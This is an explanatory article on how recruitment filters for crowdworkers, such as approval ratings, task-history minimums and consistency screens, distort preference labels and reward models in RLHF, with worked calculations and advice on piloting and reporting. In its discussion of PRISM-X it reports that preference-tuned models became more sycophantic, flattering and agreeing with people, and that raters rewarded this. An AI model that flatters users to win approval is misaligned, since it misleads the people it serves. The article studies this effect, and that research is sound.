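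When an AI model rates the outputs, the developer doesn't have to filter raters by approval rating, but people still choose the principles the model applies. In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public chosen to be representative write these principles instead of the developer. The developer still has to recruit that group well, but doesn't need a representative workforce to rate thousands of answers.

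### Three accounts of what raters are for

The right filter depends on why the developer wants other people's judgements. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three reasons. Raters may extend the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may give evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, meaning that, because of who they are, their decision gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees. The table applies this distinction to the filters a developer might use.

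| Role of the raters | Whom to recruit | Filters that fit | Filters that don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Agreement with the designers' answers | Quotas to match the public |
| Give evidence about facts | People who get such questions right | Tests with verified answers, relevant expertise | Popularity of a candidate's opinions |
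| Give evidence about a community's views | A cross-section of the community | Quotas, easy attention checks | Agreement with designers or the majority |
| Exercise authority | A random, representative group | Membership of the affected public | Agreement, task history, writing skill |

If the raters' job is only to apply the designers' judgement, the designers are in effect the target population. Excluding people who disagree with them then reduces bias, and the raters don't need to represent the public. But the developer can't describe the resulting ratings as the public's preferences.

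On questions of fact, several ordinary raters can sometimes replace one carefully selected rater. If five people are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 84% of the time, which is better than a single rater who is right 80% of the time. The advantage shrinks if they tend to make the same mistakes. Recruiting people with different experiences can make shared mistakes less likely, and Coyne adds that some harms may be apparent only to the people who suffer them.

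Evidence about a community's views normally requires a cross-section of that community. As an alternative, Coyne allows for recruiting people who are unusually good at judging what others think. A developer could test candidates for this skill by asking them to predict the results of a survey. The accuracy of their predictions would measure the skill, even if their own opinions were unusual.

Authority is the most demanding role for raters. Coyne compares raters in this role to a small legislature, and argues that their authority depends on their being selected randomly or representatively and on the developer agreeing to be bound by them. A minimum approval rating is hard to defend here, because nobody should lose a say in a public decision because a few of their surveys were rejected. Crowdwork platforms are a weak basis for authority even without a filter, since their members chose to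 join.

Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because OpenAI selected raters partly for agreement with its researchers, and Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Coyne also calls the project inconsistent for asking candidates which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, a question better suited to gathering evidence. This criticism seems a little harsh, since Coyne accepts that designers may simply want raters to follow the community's standards, in which case both parts of the selection test could serve the same purpose.

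Anthropic's project fits the evidence account better, because Bai and colleagues let workers interpret the criteria and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd". Their filters are harder to justify on that account. They needed to show that good writers judge answers more accurately if accuracy was the aim, and 20 prolific Masters were a very narrow group for collecting a range of views.

Coyne recommends that developers divide rating into separate questions and choose raters for each one. On this view, designers can settle a model's tone themselves, and people with relevant knowledge should check its facts. A cross-section of the community should judge what is offensive, and a representative body should decide whether the model takes a position on a political controversy. The main practical objection is the cost of separate recruitment and instructions for each question. Developers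 must also decide how to weight each group's labels when they conflict, for example when the most accurate answer is also the most offensive. Coyne does not solve this problem, but points out that combining several qualities into a single preference label also involves choosing weights, even if they are not stated.

The three accounts also differ in who is responsible for the result. A developer that selects raters for agreement with its own staff is fully responsible for what the model learns. If it then presents the labels as the public's independent judgement, it appears to share that responsibility with people it would have rejected for disagreeing.

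## Working out what a filter does to preference labels and reward models

A recruitment filter's effect on the final AI system depends on how the reward model handles careless labels and people missing from the sample. A short calculation for a single pair of responses shows that extra labels can largely make up for random answering, but not for habits that raters share or for the absence of people with different tastes.

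### Random answers shrink the reward gap

The formula given earlier for predicting raters' choices from the scores of two answers, A and B, is called the Bradley–Terry model. If a share $p$ of raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap between the two scores (the rewards) is

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If 75% of attentive raters prefer A, the gap is ln 3, or 1.10. Now suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the raters answer at random. Half of them will pick A by luck, so the share of labels in favour of A becomes

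$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If a fifth of the raters answer at random, the share choosing the favored response becomes 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.70, and the fitted reward gap falls to ln(0.70/0.30), or 0.85.

The reward model still scores A above B, but the developer needs more labels to be sure of the order. The share preferring A is now 20 points from an even split instead of 25. The number of labels needed is inversely proportional to the square of that distance, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.8², or about 1.56. A project that needed 1,000 labels from attentive raters would need about 1,560 from this mixture. A filter that removed all the random answering and changed nothing else would therefore be worth paying up to 56% more per label for.

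Extra labels don't restore the size of the gap, which would still be 0.85 with an unlimited number. Strong preferences shrink the most:

| Attentive raters who prefer A | Labels for A when 20% of raters guess | True gap | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 54% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 75% | 70% | 1.10 | 0.85 |
| 95% | 86% | 2.94 | 1.82 |
| 99% | 89% | 4.60 | 2.11 |

Even an answer that every attentive rater rejects gets 10% of the labels, so no fitted reward gap can exceed ln 9, or 2.20. This could matter when a developer wants a near-unanimous judgement, such as that an answer is dangerous, to outweigh a mild preference about tone. Among attentive raters, a 99% preference produces a gap about four times as large as a 75% preference does, but including the random labels reduces that ratio to 2.5.

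Raters probably don't guess equally often on every task. If they guess on 10% of short comparisons and 40% of long ones, the same 75% preference produces a fitted gap of 0.97 for short answers and 0.62 for long ones. The reward model would then give quality less weight in long answers only because the raters read them less carefully.

### Habits and missing raters

Suppose A is the shorter of two answers and 60% of attentive raters prefer it. The table compares what happens when a fifth of the raters guess, when a fifth always choose the longer answer, and when a filter excludes a fifth of the people.

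| Source of the labels | Share choosing A | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, all attentive | 60% | 0.41 |
| 20% answer at random | 58% | 0.32 |
| 20% always choose the longer answer | 48% | −0.08 |
| All attentive, but a filter has excluded 20% of people, 90% of whom prefer A | 52.5% | 0.10 |

Random answering weakens the preference for A, but the length habit reverses it. Any shorter answer would lose to the longer one if fewer than 62.5% of the attentive raters preferred it. Collecting more labels would only make the wrong order look more certain.

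Always choosing the answer on the left does less harm than choosing by length. If the developer shows the answers in random order, always choosing the left one has the same effect as choosing at random. Shuffling can't remove the influence of length, because an answer's length doesn't depend on where it appears.

Collecting more labels from the same filtered pool can't fix the problem in the last row of the table either, because the excluded people's preferences never enter the data. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, admitting only experienced workers raised the share choosing X from 54% to 59%, which would more than double the fitted gap, from 0.16 to 0.36. Selecting raters for agreement can distort the gap even more. If everyone who remains prefers the same answer, the fitted gap has no upper limit.

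There is good evidence that the length of an answer influences raters, and that this influence carries over to trained models. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected ratings of AI answers from 1,500 people on Prolific in late 2023. For *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) used those ratings to tune a small Llama model, and 530 of the original raters came back to judge the result. Without knowing which was which, each rater compared the original model, a version tuned on everyone's ratings, a version also tuned to that rater's own ratings, and a model that had only a written description of the rater. The tuning method learns from preferences without a separate reward model, but it uses the same kind of formula as a reward model.

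After seeing one response from each model, the returning raters chose the version tuned on pooled ratings 28.5% of the time and the original 22.0% of the time. Each extra 100 characters in a response was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. The tuned models' first responses averaged 355 characters and the original model's 306, a difference that would correspond to about 1.25 times the odds. The pooled version's actual odds were 1.31 times the original's, so length could account for most of its advantage. Adjusting for length sharply reduced that advantage, but the version tuned to each person's own ratings kept a significant lead.

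Some of this is reasonable, because longer answers often contain more information, and the raters also rewarded specific answers. But the tuned models had also become more sycophantic, meaning they agreed with people and flattered them more, and raters scored sycophantic answers higher even after the adjustment for length. Attention checks would not remove this influence, since careful readers can prefer flattery too.

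### What a consistency filter removed

A developer who has already collected ratings can exclude people whose scores seem inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points out of 100, but both figures overstate the filter's effect.

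The researchers used PRISM and a second dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 Americans on Prolific scored 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (as harmful as possible). Li and colleagues chose the prompts to cover the whole range and to include many borderline cases.

Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by counting pairs of similar items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 among 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 among 673 in PluriHarms (36%). Many of these cases may not be inconsistent. Of the 136 in PRISM, 135 involved the same prompt but only 65 involved the same answer, and people can reasonably give different scores to different answers. The PluriHarms figure came from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs the researchers themselves considered one prompt more harmful.

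The closest matches provide stronger evidence. In 44 PRISM cases the prompt, answer and model were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same polite reply to a greeting. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference, mostly because the content gave people nothing to have a preference about, and that another 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. In PluriHarms, three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and 17% of the scores on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

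For the filter, however, the researchers used a different measure. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts into harm themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of the rater's scores on random prompts}}$$

The random sets contained as many prompts as the theme, and the researchers used only themes in which the rater had scored at least five prompts. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers then split the raters at the median ratio, so the filter removed about half of them.

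The more consistent half gave harm scores 13.2 points higher than the other half. By the bias formula, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only half as much, or 6.6 points.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, using a score of 50 as the threshold for harm. Compared with drawing from all the raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The two counts add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the headline figure probably combines them.

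Part of the 11% may be due to chance, since so many prompts were borderline. If 55% of all raters consider a prompt harmful, two random groups of five will reach opposite verdicts 48% of the time. Repeating the draws averages out much of this, but removing a random half of the raters would also have changed some verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how many.

### Noise or a different standard of harm

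Random clicking probably doesn't explain the gap between the two halves. Li and colleagues had already excluded 8 of 108 participants for failing any of three attention checks, which asked for a score within a stated range, such as 40 to 60. If all three ranges were that wide, someone who moved the slider at random would pass every check about 1% of the time. Random scores would average about 50, so if the consistent half averaged 65, for example, nearly 90% of the other half's answers would have to be random to produce the 13-point gap.

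The excluded raters weren't an obvious demographic group either. Ghafouri and colleagues tested 97 raters to see whether age, education, income, ethnicity, politics or several psychological traits predicted a person's ratio. They found no useful predictor, though with so few people they could have missed small differences. Still, a developer who compared only the raters' demographics before and after filtering might have seen little change, even though the average harm score had risen by several points.

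The measure itself may favour strict raters. Suppose two people score five prompts about weapons for harm, ranging from a history question to a request for instructions. The first considers the whole subject dangerous and scores all five at 90, but scores everything about office life at 10. The second gives the weapons prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and uses the same range for other subjects. The first person's ratio for weapons is zero and the second's is about 1, so the filter would keep the first and might exclude the second, who may have read the prompts more carefully. This could help explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm scores on average, with a correlation of −0.65.

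The same dataset contains signs of stable differences in what people consider harmful. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm scores, while people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher ones. These and other personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation in scores, and most of the variation came from the prompts.

The results show that the filter shifted the data towards a stricter standard of harm. They don't show whether that standard is closer to what people think, because the excluded raters may have been unsure, inattentive or more permissive. Asking them about the same prompts again would help separate these explanations. The second person in the weapons example would pass this test by giving the same five scores again.

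Ghafouri and colleagues didn't train a reward model, and they describe the filter's effect on one as an open question. A safety model trained on the filtered scores would probably treat more requests as harmful.

### How rankings change with the people sampled

PRISM shows more directly what happens when the mix of raters changes. Kirk and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States and 300 in the United Kingdom to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. For the rest of the world they ran 33 separate studies, with quotas for each country so that those with the most Prolific members wouldn't dominate, and balanced each national sample by gender where they could. All participants spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

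Participants chose what to talk about and scored responses from up to four of 21 AI models at the start of each conversation. The models' rankings depended on where participants were from. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall. A small Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, and a Mistral model ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, because the order of the top ten was very uncertain in random samples of 100 people.

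Differences in topic also make the rankings hard to interpret. One model did well in conversations about controversial topics but poorly when participants could talk about anything, and another did the opposite. OpenAI's GPT models ranked lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, which collects comparisons from visitors to a public website, but the two datasets differ in both raters and topics.

DICES, a 2023 dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, avoids this problem. According to Kirk and colleagues, it records the demographics of several raters for each conversation. A researcher can therefore leave out some raters and see whether the conversation's overall safety rating changes.

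Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting only some people choose the model. In each round, a group of raters chose the model with the highest average score, and the researchers calculated how well it suited everyone else. They ran the simulation separately on the American and British samples. Larger groups tended to make better choices than smaller ones. In the American sample, groups of 100 men made worse choices for the whole population than mixed groups of 100. Groups of 100 white people made better choices for the whole population than mixed groups, but worse choices for people who weren't white.

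A filter could have the same mixed effect, raising average satisfaction while making a minority worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would miss this. Even the most popular model was American raters' first choice only 45% of the time, so any single winner leaves many people preferring another model.

The simulated groups chose between finished models, which is a simpler task than training a new one. A reward model can learn from many small preferences about content and style, so excluding a group could affect its behaviour in ways that wouldn't show up in a ranking of 21 models.

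### How a small bias can grow in training

When developers train a model to get a high reward, they usually add a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use this penalty to explain how a small bias in the labels could have a larger effect on the trained model. They focus on the raters' state while working, such as distress after reading disturbing material, but the same arithmetic applies to any bias that pushes labels in one direction.

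Suppose distress affects a fraction $f$ of the labels and makes raters more likely to choose a comforting answer by an amount $\delta$. The share of labels for that answer rises by $f\delta$. If distress affects a fifth of the labels and adds 15 percentage points to each, an even split becomes 53%, and the fitted reward gap rises from zero to 0.12. In the ideal case, training then multiplies the odds that the model gives the comforting answer by

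$$e^{\Delta r/\lambda}$$

where $\Delta r$ is the change in the reward gap and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is 1, the odds rise by 13%. If it is 0.1, they more than triple. A recruitment filter that moved the labels by 3 points would have the same effect.

The formula also helps explain why random answering is easier to correct for than a preference that points in the wrong direction. If random answering reduces a gap from 1.10 to 0.85, the developer can offset the loss for that pair by making the penalty 23% weaker, but changing the penalty can't reverse a wrong preference.

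Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk add that raters who share an employer and working conditions may make similar judgements, which reduces how much information their labels contain. For $N$ labels in equal clusters of $n$, with a correlation of $\rho$ within each cluster, the effective number of independent labels is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In one of their examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200 each supply one label, and labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. Together they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The formula also applies when one person supplies several labels. If each rater's labels have the same correlation, 10,000 labels carry about as much information as 390 independent ones when 40 raters supply 250 each, and about as much as 2,900 when 400 raters supply 25 each.

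A filter that reduces the pool from 400 raters to 40 could therefore lose far more precision than it gains. Removing 20% random answering improves precision as much as collecting 1.56 times as many labels, but the smaller pool cuts the effective number of labels by a factor of more than seven. The correlation to assume is uncertain because researchers haven't directly measured it for preference labels.

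Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not test their proposed mechanism on raters or trained models. Most of the evidence they cite for distress among workers comes from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive material, rather than from comparing AI answers. They make five predictions and set out a plan for testing public models. The most direct prediction is that raters increasingly prefer comforting answers as they see more distressing material, but testing it would require developers' records of individual raters.

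### The missing experiment on recruitment filters

None of the studies described above randomly varied the required approval rating or task history and then compared models trained on the resulting sets of labels. Any claim about how these filters affect a trained model is therefore an inference from separate pieces of evidence.

Studies of AI feedback often apply the same filter to every participant. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) recruited people on Prolific and required an approval rating above 95%. Because this requirement didn't vary, the study can't show what effect it had. The study does suggest that many people who meet the threshold still give unusable responses, since attention checks, a five-minute minimum and later quality control removed about a quarter of the recruits, leaving 1,095.

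OpenAI's test of reward models on raters whose labels hadn't been used in training comes a little closer to showing what a filter does, but all of those raters had passed the same selection process.

Kirk and colleagues' follow-up to PRISM offers some indirect evidence that the choice of raters may matter less than having preference data at all. Tuning on everyone's ratings raised average satisfaction by 4.3 points out of 100, and tuning to each person's own ratings added only another 1.5. If a model fitted to someone's own preferences is only slightly better for them, replacing one broad group of raters with another might not change average satisfaction much. However, the original participants had given only about 46 ratings each, which may have been too few for the method to learn their tastes. The experiment also didn't test tuning on ratings from a narrow group, such as 20 prolific workers.

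In Arechar and Rand's pandemic samples from Mechanical Turk, 3% of workers failed a simple attention check with the old filter and 23% failed without it. If everyone who failed was guessing and everyone else was attentive, a developer who dropped the filter would need about 59% more labels to make up for the guessing. This is probably an overestimate, since few of the new recruits seemed to answer at random throughout.

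Robinson and colleagues estimated that a minimum of 100 tasks excluded about 35% of workers. Suppose these newcomers were 15 percentage points less likely than other workers to prefer that an AI system give cautious rather than bold advice, a gap about as large as the one in the Asian disease problem. If the whole pool were evenly divided, excluding the newcomers would produce a 55% majority for caution and a fitted reward gap of 0.21. Dropping the minimum would correct little of this, so the developer would have to reserve places for newcomers and pay for the extra labels.

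## Testing, correcting and reporting the filter

Researchers set very different filters on Prolific. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) required an approval rating above 95% and at least 10 past submissions, while *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) required a perfect rating and at least 100 past tasks. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) required a 95% rating, at least 50 past studies and no more than 10,000 submissions. Later exclusions were still needed even with a perfect rating, since the researchers who required one dropped 38 of 118 participants. Requesters should therefore test a filter before collecting a lot of data.

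### Running a randomised pilot

The pilot compares a filtered arm, limited to people who meet the requirement, with an arm open to everyone. Before the pilot starts, the requester should write down the main question, the largest acceptable shift in its answer, and which results would lead them to keep or drop the filter. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, recommends registering hypotheses, thresholds and decision rules before an evaluation runs.

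Both arms need the same title, pay and text, and nobody should be able to take part twice. Timing is harder to get right. One of the ten researchers interviewed for *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments* (Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues, 2021) pointed out that a task posted at 1 p.m. today reaches slightly different people from one posted at 1 p.m. tomorrow. Running both arms at once avoids this, but people who don't meet the requirement will be overrepresented in the open arm because it is the only one they can take. If they are 30% of the people who turn up, and the rest split evenly between the arms, they will make up 46% of the open arm rather than 30%, so the pilot will exaggerate the filter's effect. It is better to divide the places into small batches, randomly choose half of the batches to be filtered, and post one batch at a time over the same few days.

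The requester then compares the two arms on data quality, composition (such as age, education and task history) and answers. If the answers differ, the requester can repeat the comparison with only the people who passed checks placed before the main question. The gap probably came from careless answers if it disappears, but if it remains, it suggests a difference in opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 workers, the gap between the open and filtered samples is about 5 points with or without the inattentive workers.

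For an answer that about half of people choose, the number of people needed in each arm is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

where $p$ is the share who choose the answer and $d$ is the shift to detect. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real shift.

| People in each arm | Smallest shift the pilot will usually detect |
|---|---|
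| 15 | about 50 points |
| 50 | 28 points |
| 100 | 20 points |
| 390 | 10 points |
| 1,570 | 5 points |

Small pilots therefore detect only very large shifts. Aguinis and colleagues recommend a pilot with at least 10 to 30 participants, which is enough to reveal a confusing instruction but not to compare two filters. At the $4.50 that *Pushback in a Haystack* paid for 15 minutes, a pilot able to detect a 10-point shift would cost about $3,500 before fees, and detecting a 5-point shift would cost about $14,000. The $3,500 pilot would detect the 5-point gap in the 1,000-worker example only about a quarter of the time.

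Large differences in quality take fewer people to detect. If 3% of one arm and 23% of the other failed a simple attention check, as in Arechar and Rand's pandemic samples, about 40 people per arm would usually be enough. So a small pilot can show that a filter improves attention but miss its effect on opinions.

A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that the filter is harmless. With 390 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate, so even if the pilot finds no difference, a shift of 6 points is still plausible. The requester should check whether the whole interval falls within the limit set in advance.

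A pilot can use fewer people if it compares those who meet the requirement with those who don't, instead of with everyone. Suppose the filter excludes 30% of the pool, and the two groups' answers differ by 20 points. The filtered and open arms would then differ by only 6 points, which would take about 1,090 people in each arm to detect. Comparing the two groups directly takes only about 100 people in each. Multiplying the gap between the groups by the share excluded gives the bias, about as precisely as the larger pilot would. This works only if the platform lets requesters recruit people below the threshold, as Prolific does for past studies, and the requester knows what share of the pool the filter excludes.

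The two designs also measure slightly different things. An open arm shows how the result would change if the requester dropped the filter. It may barely change, because experienced workers take most of the places anyway. A separate sample of excluded people shows how far the filtered result is from the whole pool's opinion.

### Quotas and weights

If the pilot shows that the filter shifts the answers, the requester can set quotas for experience and background. Quotas work well for a few characteristics, but each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups to fill. Three levels of experience, three age groups and two genders make 18 combinations, which leaves about 17 people in each for a sample of 300.

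Quotas also depend on accurate information about workers. When Huang and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers which personal questions they would answer untruthfully, 52% named age, 41.5% gender and 32.2% education. The platform records task history itself, so workers can't misreport it. For other characteristics, a test may be better than a question. After other researchers had reported many Chinese-speaking bots, *Pushback in a Haystack* had participants write a phrase by hand to show they were fluent in Chinese.

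Weighting adjusts the mix after data collection. Each person's answer counts in proportion to

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{group's share of the target population}}{\text{group's share of the sample}}$$

In the 1,000-worker example, removing the inattentive workers left a sample with 25% new workers instead of 30%, and an estimate of 55%. Weighting each new worker by 0.30/0.25, or 1.2, and each experienced worker by 0.70/0.75, or 0.93, returns the estimate to the true 54%.

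Weighting can't correct for random answers. In the version of the example where 80% of experienced workers and 60% of new ones prefer X, the unfiltered sample already contains the right share of each group, but random answers lower its result from 74% to 71%.

Weighting also can't help if the filter admitted no new workers, because there are no answers to give more weight to. Kummerfeld suggests weighting to make a screened sample more representative for subjective tasks, but that works only if the screening leaves some people from every group that matters. A few people aren't enough either. If 30 of 1,000 participants are new and the target is 30%, each new worker's answer counts ten times, and the weighted sample is only about as precise as a sample of 285 equally weighted people.

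The calculation assumes that attentive and inattentive new workers hold the same opinions, which is true in the example by design but may not be in practice. Weighting by experience is possible when the target is the platform's pool, but almost nobody in the general public has done a paid online task. A requester who wants to describe the public can weight by age or education, but this won't remove any difference that comes from task experience.

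### Estimating each rater's reliability

When several raters label the same items, a requester can keep everyone and give less weight to those who seem unreliable. Dawid and Skene published the classic model for this in 1979. It estimates the correct labels and the raters' accuracy together, usually starting from majority votes. *Towards Good Practices for Efficiently Annotating Large-Scale Image Classification Datasets* (2021) describes how the calculation alternates between finding the most likely labels given the raters' accuracy and re-estimating accuracy given those labels.

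Suppose three raters judge whether a chatbot's answer contains a factual error. From other items, the model estimates that rater A is right 90% of the time, and B and C 60% of the time. A reports an error, while B and C report none. If errors are present half the time and the raters make mistakes independently, the odds that there is an error are

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = \frac{0.144}{0.036} = 4$$

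The model therefore gives an 80% chance that A is right, even though a majority vote would go the other way.

*Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) calls this version, with one accuracy figure per rater, the "one-coin" model. The full model also allows for raters who make some kinds of mistakes more often than other kinds, but with five possible labels it has to estimate 20 numbers per rater, and it often overfits small datasets.

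*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting in a simulation with three labels per item. The model recovered 88.2% of the correct labels, and majority voting recovered 81.2%. Two of the 12 simulated raters were wrong more often than right, which favors the model because it can learn to reverse their answers. Without those two raters, its advantage fell to between 3.0 and 3.5 percentage points.

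### When the model treats a minority view as error

The Dawid–Skene model assumes that each item has one correct label. On a question of taste, an attentive rater who disagrees with the majority on half the items gets an estimated accuracy of about 50%, the same as someone who guesses. The model gives both almost no weight. If the rater disagrees on nearly every item, the model treats their votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

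Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (*NUTMEG*, 2025) ran a simulation with 150 raters, about a fifth of them in a minority group, and five labels per item. As the groups disagreed on a larger share of items, the Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods continued to recover the majority's opinion but became worse at recovering the minority's.

Their alternative estimates a separate correct answer for each group, so a rater loses weight only for disagreeing with their own group's answer. In the simulation, it recovered most of the minority's opinions when there were enough minority raters. When the minority was 30% of raters, five labels per item gave 92% accuracy on its opinions. When it was 10%, even 15 labels per item didn't reach that accuracy. With five random labels per item and a 10% minority, 59% of items would have no minority rater.

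The method was also less useful on real data than in the simulation. It improved a model's predictions of how polite different groups found a text, but made no significant difference to its predictions of how offensive they found it. The developer has to know which groups matter, and the method still treats disagreement within a group as error. A requester could define the groups by task history, but Ivey and colleagues tested only demographic groups.

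In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when requesters use such methods to exclude people. They used the DICES ratings of chatbot safety and the survey by Huang and colleagues. Earlier quality checks had marked 19 of 123 raters as careless in DICES and 40 of 207 in the survey. The researchers ranked raters by three methods, each using only the raters' labels, and removed the lowest-ranked.

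On DICES, two of the methods identified careless raters best when they removed only 2–4% of people. On the survey, no method classified people more accurately than removing nobody. Removing more than about 5% generally moved the average answers further from those of the genuine raters. If a requester knew that 15% of raters were careless and removed the lowest-ranked 15%, they would therefore have lost many genuine dissenters.

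Most of the careless raters looked like everyone else. Those who stood out gave nearly the same answer every time. Methods based on agreement are best at catching random answers, and someone who always picks the most common answer agrees with many people and can look reliable. The study covers only two datasets, and the earlier checks may have mislabelled some people, but it is still a good reason not to exclude many people for unusual opinions. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding evidence that doesn't depend on opinions, such as test questions with known answers.

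### What to report

Researchers often leave out the details a reader would need to judge a filter. Ramírez and colleagues examined 171 papers on crowdsourcing experiments from 2013 to 2020. Only 14.6% gave the dates of the experiment and 12.9% explained how they sampled workers, while 62% stated who was eligible. Between a fifth and a third reported excluded participants or discarded data. Their 37-item checklist covers these points. Combined with other reporting guidelines, it suggests that a report on recruited participants or raters should include:

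- the platform, the dates and times, and whether the task went out in one batch or several;
- every threshold and quota, and any screening by the platform or a supplier;
- the number of people excluded at each stage, in order, and the number who dropped out;
- the hourly pay, including pay for qualification tests;
- the sample's demographics and task history;
- the main results with and without exclusions;
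- each person's answers under a code that allows others to reanalyse them.

The order in which exclusion rules are applied affects how many people each rule appears to remove. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) recruited 400 people through Prolific and excluded 11 for answering too few items, then 158 for failing check questions, then 18 for answering too fast. Many of the 158 would also have failed the speed rule, so applying that rule first would have made speed look like a much bigger problem. Aguinis and colleagues advise recruiting 15–30% more people than needed, which covers losses of 13–23%. The word overuse study lost 46.8% of its recruits and would have needed to recruit 88% more people than needed to cover that loss.

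A report should also include exclusion rules that removed nobody. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports a plan to exclude anyone who finished in under four minutes, though nobody finished that quickly. Results calculated without exclusions matter most when a check came after an experimental treatment.

Exact wording matters when reporting human baselines, the scores that developers compare with an AI system's. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) recruited 424 fact checkers from a pre-screened Prolific pool, with approval ratings of at least 80%, and excluded four for failing "to pass 1 out of 3 attention checks". This could mean that one failure was enough for exclusion, or that a person had to fail all three. The paper does state that participants had experience evaluating AI models, so readers won't mistake the baseline for the performance of ordinary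 adults. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state the number of people in a human baseline and any important differences between their test and the AI system's.

*CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) provides questions for documenting datasets, covering which perspectives the developer chose to favour or screen out and how individual answers relate to the published labels. A majority label alone doesn't show whether the vote was 3–2 or 5–0, or who disagreed.

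Huang and colleagues warn that a search for a Mechanical Turk worker's ID could reveal the person's name, photographs and product reviews. Researchers who publish individual answers should replace platform IDs with random codes and give task history in broad ranges instead of exact counts. They should also mark excluded answers instead of deleting them. Fleisig and colleagues considered 22 datasets for their study and found only two that still had enough information about careless raters.

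### Choosing a starting filter

A requester still has to choose a filter to test in the pilot. For factual work, Kummerfeld suggests running a short paid task with few or no requirements, then inviting back the workers who did well. With this approach, newcomers also don't have to do months of low-paid work to qualify.

For safety judgements, the choice depends on whether raters are applying a written policy or giving their own view of harm. Díaz and colleagues use an invented project on toxic tweets to show how the two can overlap. The project favours people who have experienced online harassment, and screens out anyone who doesn't recognise several tweets that the team considers unambiguously toxic. This test is reasonable if the examples are clear, but borderline examples would select people who agree with the team.

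The table separates what the evidence supports from what is judgement. Much of the evidence comes from Mechanical Turk, so applying it to current platforms also takes some judgement.

| Purpose | Starting filter | Based on evidence | Based on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual labelling | Vetted platform, no minimum task count, a short paid test with known answers, and several labels per item | Many workers with high ratings and long records still labelled inaccurately; reliability models beat majority votes in simulations | The pass mark, and dropping the minimum count entirely |
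| Psychological experiment | Vetted platform, two easy checks before the treatment, and a maximum number of past studies if the materials are well known | Repeating a task shrinks its effects; early checks improved data without making samples noticeably less representative | Where to set the maximum, and adding no approval threshold |
| Preference data | Vetted platform, places reserved by experience and background, no screening for agreement, and many raters with few labels each | Screening by agreement can remove genuine dissenters; newcomers differed from experienced workers on some questions | The share of places to reserve, and the assumption that experience affects preferences about AI |
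| Safety judgements | For a written policy, a paid test on clear cases; for people's own views of harm, the preference-data filter plus extra places for those most exposed to the harm | Removing many raters for unusual labels distorted safety ratings; people who had experienced more online abuse gave higher harm scores | Which cases are clear, and how much weight each group should have |
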